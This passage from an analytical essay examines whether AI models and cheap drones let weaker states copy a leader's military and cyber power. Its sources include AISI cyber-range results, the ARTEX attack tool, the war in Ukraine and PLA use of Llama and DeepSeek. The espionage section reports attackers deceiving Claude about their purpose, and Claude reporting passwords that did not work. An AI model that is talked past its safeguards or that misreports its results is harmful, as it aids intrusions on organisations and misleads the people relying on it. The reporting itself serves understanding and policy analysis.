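Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz to roughly 100,000 computers, and anyone has been able to study its code since 2010. It did almost no harm to those computers because it attacked only equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz. For the same reason, a copy was of little direct use for sabotaging a different factory. Rivals gain less from copying a cyber weapon the more closely it is tailored to its target.

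Max Smeets extends this argument from single weapons to whole armed forces in *No Shortcuts* (2022). More than 40 states have set up some kind of military cyber command, but he thinks few of them can do much with it. He lists five things such a force needs: people, exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), other tools, infrastructure and an organisation. Of these, EternalBlue supplied one exploit. Smeets puts people first, including analysts who understand the target, testers, system administrators and lawyers as well as hackers. Infrastructure includes the computers used to run operations and the simulated networks used to rehearse them.

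All three wrote before AI could do much hacking. If software can now find the flaws, write the tools and do the operators' work, a follower can copy much of what Smeets said it would have to build itself.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much of this work AI can do. It built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over without human help. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

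AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April the earlier version had got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. An industrial simulation is closer to Stuxnet's task than an office network is, but Stuxnet's developers also had to find out how a secret plant worked and get their software into it.

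Real networks can be much harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no staff trying to stop the intruder and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

### How far the copyable models trail

These results are all for closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

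AISI estimates from these comparisons that the lag on cyber tasks has narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI itself points out most of the estimate's weaknesses. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It has only a few simulated networks, and a model that gets stuck on one may have hit a hard step or lost track of a long job. The most serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will repeat them on the same schedule. Barry's *Open-weight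 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a different index, puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the long end of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

AISI's estimates of the speed of progress help show how large a difference in ability such a lag represents. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a follower four months behind can, and 2.8 times as long as a follower seven months behind can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, though AISI couldn't measure by how much because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. If progress has permanently sped up, the same lag now means a larger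 difference in ability.

An attacker using a cheap follower model can make up for some of this by making more attempts. AISI compared Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 45 times for the cost of running Opus once.

Kimi K3 shows how much repeated attempts might matter. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, about three months after the first model did. By then, the best American models succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But an attacker on a real network might not get ten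 attempts, since each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice.

### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a better-defended network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the network.

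The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI thinks open-weight models may have similar abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If those models cost about as much to run, the price would deter few states or criminal groups.

The test still left out much of what makes a real organisation hard to attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences because they didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies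 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Spies as customers

Attackers were already using AI before open-weight models could do this much. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

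The group used Claude as a customer, after deceiving the model about the purpose of the work, and copied nothing from Anthropic. Most of its other tools were ordinary programs that anyone can download. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the intrusions. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, and approved what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

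Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the group had to check its results. Checking requires the skill to tell a real success from an invented one, which a state intelligence service has and a beginner may not.

A larger disadvantage of relying on the leader's own model was that Anthropic could study what the attackers had done. Over ten days of investigation, it also closed the accounts it found and warned the victims. It couldn't have done any of this if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own computers. Spies therefore have to choose between the best closed model, which reveals their operation to an American company, and an older open-weight model that gives them more privacy.

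Nearly everything known about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which saw only what happened on its own service. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, and its account ends by recommending that security teams use AI. Its figure of 80 to 90 per cent is an estimate of effort and doesn't measure how much the group would have achieved without Claude. A well-resourced state group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations anyway.

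### A hacking tool that its author couldn't withdraw

Epoch AI reports an argument that sceptics could make for much of 2026, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and yet its release brought no catastrophe. However, the public version had safeguards, and attackers needed time to build tools around the new models.

A Chinese engineer released one such tool, ARTEX, that summer. It has no AI model of its own but connects to whichever one its user chooses and directs it through an attack. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, he meant it for security teams testing their own systems. He took it offline on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to spread, according to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. By November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations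 visible on the internet.

The people using it weren't all beginners, and some weren't even poor. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several cases:

- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
- The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine.
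- Microsoft attributes to a group aligned with China an October attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. At least 162 customer environments were breached in it.

Most of the attackers didn't use the best model they could get. The FBI found that models from DeepSeek's Flash family were the most common choice on attackers' installations, because they were capable enough, cost little and didn't seem to refuse requests. A lag of some months made little difference to these attackers. This is fairly strong evidence that an older, copyable model is good enough to do harm, as Brundage had expected.

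It's weaker evidence that the ranking of states has changed. Two of these three cases involve groups linked to China, already a leading cyber power, and ARTEX let them attack more organisations at once. Attacks on governments have also become more common. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack, according to Engadget. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to these attacks, or whether any attackers gained anything a state would count as power.

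### How much AI helps a beginner

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. The best experiment on beginners, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete, and about half could use leading AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

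Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which is different from helping them complete the attack. Refusals also slowed half of the people with AI.

The trial and the FBI's warning don't necessarily contradict each other. The trial's participants asked models for help and did much of the work themselves, while a user of ARTEX sets a goal and leaves most of the work to the software. The models had also improved a great deal by the autumn of 2026. But the FBI was describing successful attackers, and nobody has counted the beginners who tried ARTEX and failed.

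AI has probably weakened the part of Smeets's argument that concerns operators and the people who write exploits and tools, but it has less effect on the rest of his list. A cyber command still has to decide which enemy system matters, get access to it, and have a use for that access when its army needs it. A general who wants a particular air defence network switched off on a particular night can't substitute another target, as a criminal can when he attacks 200 organisations and profits from whichever nine he breaks into.

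### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can copy the same models, and they can also copy patches. Microsoft released the patch for EternalBlue 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so every victim on a supported version of Windows could have installed it in time.

Many hadn't installed the patch. Somebody has to check that a patch doesn't break other programs, find a time when the computers can be offline, and deal with old equipment that can't run it. The hospitals were in much the same position as an army with a copied model it can't use. AI makes this worse in one way, because it speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they can't be maintained, though he admits that little of his advice is new.

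*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reviews nine standard arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help more. An attacker needs only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and outnumber attackers. AI could strengthen either side's advantages. It could, for example, watch a network overnight for a company that can't afford night staff, or help an attacker try every neglected website a company has put online.

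Some defenders will probably gain more than others. A new model can improve the security teams that a large bank already has working around the clock, but a small organisation may have nobody to read the model's warnings. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports that the FBI has begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against tools like ARTEX. Such help may matter more to small organisations than access to a better model.

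If the leader's armed forces and intelligence agencies defend themselves better than its hospitals and local governments do, a copied tool gives a weaker state more power to hurt civilians than to weaken the leader's forces. That power can still be useful for coercion, especially for a state like North Korea, which has few computers for an enemy to attack in return. But disrupting hospitals also gives the leader a reason to retaliate by other means, where it keeps its advantage.

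The leader also gets new models first, and restricting their release can give its hackers as well as its defenders a head start. Anthropic has reportedly placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and The Next Web writes that the agency could use it against networks in countries such as China and Iran. A follower that downloads a comparable model half a year later won't get the engineers, and by then the leader may have fixed the flaws the model is best at finding.

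## What armed forces have made of the same drones and AI models

Unlike a hacker's program, which does its damage on the victim's own computers, military software usually depends on building drones and training crews, and it has to work while an enemy jams the radio link between them. The war in Ukraine is the best test of the copying argument under these conditions, because Ukraine and Russia can buy much the same parts and have had years to copy each other.

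### Copying across the front line

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. A pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and flies it, carrying an explosive charge, into the target. The motors, batteries and circuit boards are mostly commercial goods, and many come from China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Ukrainian manufacturers have also relied heavily on Chinese parts.

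Neither Ukraine nor Russia could keep a new drone design to itself for long. Ukrainian units were the first to use FPVs in large numbers, and Russian units followed in 2023. Each side then learned to jam the other's radio links. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jamming can't affect, and by early 2025 Ukrainian companies were supplying their own. Both armies collect each other's wrecked drones, and engineers can take them apart to see how they work. Copying these drones is much more like Farley's case of assembling existing parts than like building a stealth fighter.

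Reorganising took longer. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in June 2024, and Russia did the same about 17 months later, in November 2025. The real delay was probably shorter, since Russia had already created a specialist drone centre, Rubikon, in 2024. One of Rubikon's main jobs is to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, who take longer to replace than their drones.

AI mostly helps in the last part of a flight, where jamming is often worst. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and a program on board tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. The program can be small. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), Ukraine is using models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. They run on the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. Kempkey and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet,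 a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, also carries an Nvidia Jetson module. Both countries therefore use the same family of American chips for the same purpose, even though Russia is under American sanctions.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But she reported that only about 10,000 of the roughly 2 million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 had it. Copying the program was easy, but each drone also needed its own computer and a suitable camera.

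Other software is useful only with a network that supplies it with data. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and, according to the defence ministry in 2024, flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week. It relies on thousands of cameras in the air and a way to collect their video. A state that copied the software without such a network would have nothing for it to scan. Ukrainian forces also still had to decide which of the flagged targets to attack and find weapons to attack them with.

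By 2025 some Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues found no case of a swarm that selects and attacks targets without human input.

### Counting drones

Estimates of how many drones each country makes differ, and most come from officials. UNITED24 Media and Breaking Defense (2025) both give figures from Dan Driscoll, the US Army Secretary. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* gives figures from Ukrainian intelligence and independent analysts.

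Three more estimates cover Ukrainian production in 2026. NATO's deputy commander gives one in *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026). Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's drone programme, gave another to Reuters (Stone, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime drone output*). Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, gives the highest in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

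| Country | What the figure counts | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | All drones, 2025 | About 4 million | Driscoll; independent analysts |
| Ukraine | All drones, 2026 | Over 5 million | NATO deputy commander |
| Ukraine | Small FPVs, 2026 | 6–7 million | Metz |
| Ukraine | FPVs, 2026 | 8–9 million | Firsov |
| Russia | All drones, per year | About 4 million | Driscoll |
| Russia | All drones, per year | 1.2–1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence |
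| United States | Army purchases, per year | About 50,000 | Driscoll |
| United States | Pentagon programme, total orders by February 2027 | Just under 200,000 | Metz |

Two of the estimates for FPVs alone are higher than the estimate for all Ukrainian drones, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Firsov's figure is one serviceman's claim, not an official count. The uncertainty about Russia matters more, because Ukraine and Russia made about the same number in 2025 if Driscoll is right, but Ukraine made two to three times as many if Ukrainian intelligence is right. Ukrainian officials have a reason to stress their industry's lead, because they are asking allies to invest in it and say it could make 20 million drones a year with enough money.

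Ukraine's supply of drones has grown. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as at the same point a year earlier, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold. The headline refers to production, but these figures describe purchases. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) adds that FPV contracts by October were already 54 per cent above the total for 2025.

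The ministry also buys new designs quickly. In the first eight months of 2026 it approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, a number few peacetime armies could test and approve in that time. Nearly 91 per cent of the models came from Ukrainian companies.

The United States makes many of the world's best AI models and chips, but it is far behind in small drones. Ukraine makes about 500,000 FPVs a month by Metz's figure, so in 12 days it makes as many as the Pentagon's $1.1 billion programme will have ordered in total by February 2027. The US Army has a larger target of at least a million drones within two or three years, and in October 2025 its vice chief of staff expected to reach 10,000 a month within a year, according to DefenseScoop.

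Hardware, not software, holds the Americans back. Metz estimated that the vast majority of drones from an earlier phase of the programme contained Chinese motors. The rules now forbid Chinese motors and battery packs, and the government says it wants a supply chain entirely within the United States. That requires building American factories for cheap parts that China already mass-produces. The U.S. Army has begun to make some components in its own depots, as its *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production* describes.

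The Pentagon is also buying Ukrainian experience. It ordered 1,320 FPV drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, and it requires Ukrainian companies that want future orders to manufacture in the United States. The six Ukrainian companies it invited to a test in August were all in joint ventures with American manufacturers or moving towards them. A joint venture brings over people who know which parts fail and how Russian jamming affects drones, which the Americans couldn't learn from drawings.

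The comparison counts against a simple version of the sceptics' argument, in which the richest state always gets the most out of a widely available technology. Ukraine had far less money than the United States but a much more urgent reason to change. This doesn't mean that Ukraine is the stronger military power. The United States can strike distant targets with aircraft and missiles that Ukraine lacks, and it hasn't had to hold a long front against a larger army.

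### Do drones level military power?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined this question in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, using the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An attacker tries to stay off the enemy's radar while locating targets, and a defender tries to see the attacker without revealing its own position. Both tasks require skilled people and expensive supporting equipment, so Calcara and colleagues expected drones alone to be of little help to a weak army.

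In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed so much Armenian equipment that many people thought the war showed the opposite. But Azerbaijan was the stronger side, and Turkey also supplied it with electronic warfare units, aircraft and skilled troops. By some accounts, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Armenia had only a modest drone fleet and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. It also placed its air defences badly and moved troops in the open by day.

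Drones played no part in the attack that decided the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city of Shusha. Fog then grounded the drones, and the soldiers took the city in street fighting.

Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had not had an equalising effect, and they doubted that drones alone could make up for Ukraine's conventional inferiority to Russia. But they studied only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours at medium altitude. The war in Ukraine has mostly supported their conclusion about that type. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences.

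FPVs are harder to fit into the theory. They fly low, cost less than almost any missile that could shoot them down, and are used in such numbers that an army can accept losing most of them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best together with artillery. FPVs therefore still require skill and supporting weapons, but an army can evidently do a great deal of damage with them without controlling the sky.

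Small drones narrowed one gap in the winter of 2023–24, when Ukraine ran short of artillery shells and used FPVs to replace some of the missing firepower. Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of soldiers, now often have only a few, because drones spot and attack larger groups.

Russia has the same drones, however, so attacking is dangerous for Ukraine too. Widespread copying seems to have helped whichever side is defending, as the machine gun did once both sides had it. This helps a weaker state survive but is less useful for retaking territory. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Amos Fox's argument that drones have been strategically irrelevant because they can't take or hold ground. His argument goes too far, since stopping an enemy from taking ground is also a strategic result.

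Foreign funding makes it hard to judge how much the drones themselves reduced Ukraine's military disadvantage. TechRadar puts German aid at about $5.8 billion for 2026, and the European Union has approved up to $104 billion in loans. A poor state without such funding could copy every Ukrainian design and still be unable to afford millions of drones a year. *The drone revolution?* criticises Calcara and his colleagues for dividing writers into believers and sceptics with little room in between, and Ukraine's case falls somewhere between those two positions.

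### What a cheap hit is worth

Gupta and Reddie argue that a weaker state doesn't need parity, because what matters is the exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of what it destroys. A simple model that helps a cheap drone hit an expensive vehicle can matter more in war than a far more powerful language model. They think American policy has focused on the computing power behind the largest models and so has missed the systems that enemies are most likely to use. They call this mistake the "LLM Mirage", after large language models.

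If a drone costs c, destroys its target with probability p, and the target is worth V, the average value destroyed for each dollar spent is

pV/c.

Suppose one hit from a $500 FPV drone destroys a $3 million tank. If each drone has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, the attacker needs an average of 6.7 drones per tank, which cost about $3,300. If guidance adds $200 to the price of each drone and raises the chance to 75 per cent, the attacker needs an average of 1.3 drones, which cost about $930. These prices are illustrative, and real tanks often survive several hits.

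In this example, AI guidance saves only about $2,400 per tank destroyed, which is trivial beside the price of a tank. The attacker was already far ahead on cost because the drone was so cheap. AI helps more by letting the same drones and pilots destroy five times as many tanks. The cost advantage therefore comes mostly from cheap hardware, and AI matters most to an army that is short of drones or pilots.

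The formula also shows why copying may not restore the old balance. If both sides get the guidance, p rises for both, but the side with more expensive equipment within reach has more to lose. This is why Gupta and Reddie worry about the United States, whose forces depend on aircraft carriers and advanced fighters.

Distance protects many of those forces. An FPV drone flies perhaps 20 kilometres, and an enemy who wants to hit a carrier in the open Pacific usually needs satellites to find it and long-range missiles to reach it. Ukraine overcame the distance in June 2025 by smuggling 117 drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even ten bombers were worth far more than the drones. But the operation took more than eighteen months to prepare, and the guidance software was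 probably the easiest part to copy.

Defence also gets cheaper. Ukraine now makes interceptor drones that destroy other drones, so it doesn't have to fire an expensive missile at each one. Gupta and Reddie's prediction depends on how exchange ratios change when such defences appear, but they don't measure the ratios before and after.

The other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is evidence of what somebody wanted a model to do, but a navy would still need sensors that can photograph a moving destroyer and weapons that can reach it in time.

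The drone war supports Gupta and Reddie's point about export controls. Sanctions haven't kept Jetson modules out of Russian drones, and a rule aimed at huge training runs wouldn't cover a model with a few million parameters. But they don't claim that compute is irrelevant, and the scale of an AI effort can still depend on it, as with the intelligence service running 10,000 agents.

### What smaller wars pass on

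Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars other than direct conflicts between great powers speed up the development and spread of military AI. They count the war in Ukraine among these because only one side is a great power. In peacetime an army can test a drone on a range, but in a war it learns within days whether the drone survives real jamming. The participants then pass on what they learn.

The main example is the exchange among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Iran designed the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and Russia used it in Ukraine. The versions Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon incorporated lessons from Ukraine. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Those who go home will bring back experience of the production line, which takes longer than copying a file but transfers more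 tacit knowledge.

Stronger states can also copy weaker states' designs. The United States captured a Shahed, copied it as a drone called LUCAS and had a squadron of the copies in the Middle East by December 2025. That was about three years after Russia began using Shaheds in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, even though an industry that can build the F-35 can easily copy a simple drone. The US military seems to have been slow mainly because it took years to decide it wanted such a weapon.

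Most of this evidence concerns drones rather than AI. Kempkey and her colleagues call the spread of AI-enabled capabilities from such wars nearly certain and already visible, but the transfers they document are mainly of airframes, electronics and training. They acknowledge that what armed groups have gained so far "is human skill, not AI knowledge."

Even for drones, some of the links between the war in Ukraine and what armed groups elsewhere can do are weak. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebel group HTS, but HTS had made its own drones since 2019, and the help played only a modest role in its victory.

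A better example of AI spreading from the war is Britain's agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data in developing drone swarms, which the Kyiv Independent mentions. Pictures of real targets under jamming are among the hardest inputs to get in peacetime. They are as easy to copy as software, but Ukraine can choose who receives them, so its allies may gain much more from the war than a country that has only downloaded the same models.

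### Chinese copies of Llama and DeepSeek

Armed forces can also download large language models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. Their model, ChatBIT, answered questions about military matters, and they hoped it could help with intelligence and operational decisions. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a very small amount for a language model.

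Meta's licence forbade military use, but the researchers evidently used its model anyway. Their paper is evidence only of research, since they didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They claimed that it outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this.

DeepSeek's models brought the PLA closer to using AI in practice. In an October 2025 investigation, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows that an office wants to buy something, but the supplier may deliver late or not at all. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. The speed doesn't show that the assessments were any good.

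In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms company, exhibited a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters couldn't establish whether companies had built all the products described in the documents it reviewed, and exhibiting a vehicle doesn't show that military units use it every day.

The clearest case of actual use is medical. According to the South China Morning Post, a PLA hospital began using the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 to help doctors plan treatment. DeepSeek had built that version by training a Llama model on R1's outputs. American weights thus reached a Chinese military hospital through a Chinese company within weeks of R1's release.

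*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned defence companies and military-linked institutes were still the leading suppliers, but that most of the organisations that won more than one contract came from outside the traditional defence industry. This is better evidence about the PLA's links with civilian technology companies than the 2013 book that Ding and Dafoe cited, and it suggests that those links have grown. Contract awards don't show how well units use what the PLA buys, and the PLA keeps its most important systems secret.

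### American commercial models and their owners

The leading AI companies were American, yet the US armed forces also took time to use their models. The Air Force introduced an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024. In April 2025 the Army blocked it from its own networks because of concerns about data security.

Use then grew quickly. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about 3 million soldiers, civilians and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the Pentagon reported more than a million users, far more than any documented use in the PLA. However, that number includes anyone who has tried the site once, and most use is probably for office work such as summarising documents.

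Some uses were closer to combat. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report didn't establish what Claude contributed or whether the raid would have gone differently without it.

The owners of the models then became an obstacle. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks the same day. The Pentagon got six months to phase Claude out,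 which indicates how hard it is to replace a model that people have built into their work. Anthropic went to court in March.

Even after this, the military remained interested in Anthropic's models. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has since reportedly worked with the company's engineers on Mythos. Officials evidently didn't see the available models as interchangeable.

The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama faced no such dispute, because they ran the model on their own computers. The US military has better models, but their makers can object to particular uses. In November 2024, days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence agencies and contractors could use Llama, so they can also run it on their own computers.

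Neither country has published evidence that a language model changed the result of a battle. For now, the small programs that guide drones have a much better documented effect in combat, as Gupta and Reddie would expect. Secrecy may partly explain this difference, since few people can see how a headquarters chooses its targets, whereas anyone can examine a crashed drone.

### Weeks, months and years

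A PLA hospital had R1 within weeks of its release, and one side in Ukraine copied the other's new kind of drone in about a year or less. In both cases the follower already had most of what it needed, since the hospital had computers and the drone workshops were building similar drones every day.

Russia took about 17 months longer than Ukraine to create a separate military branch for drones. The United States had the money and the engineers throughout, but it took three years to field a copy of the Shahed. In July 2026, more than four years into the war, Metz still described the American effort to build a small-drone industry as in its earliest and hardest phase.

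Countries still differ greatly in their factories, access to battlefield data and choice of suppliers, and the country with the best AI does not always have the advantage. Driscoll thought China could probably make over 8 million drones a year, more than twice as many as Ukraine or Russia. TechRadar's estimate is much lower, at about 2 million, most of them simple civilian models. Even if the lower figure is right, China supplies many of the parts in other countries' drones and can restrict those exports, whereas no one can restrict a model whose weights are already public.
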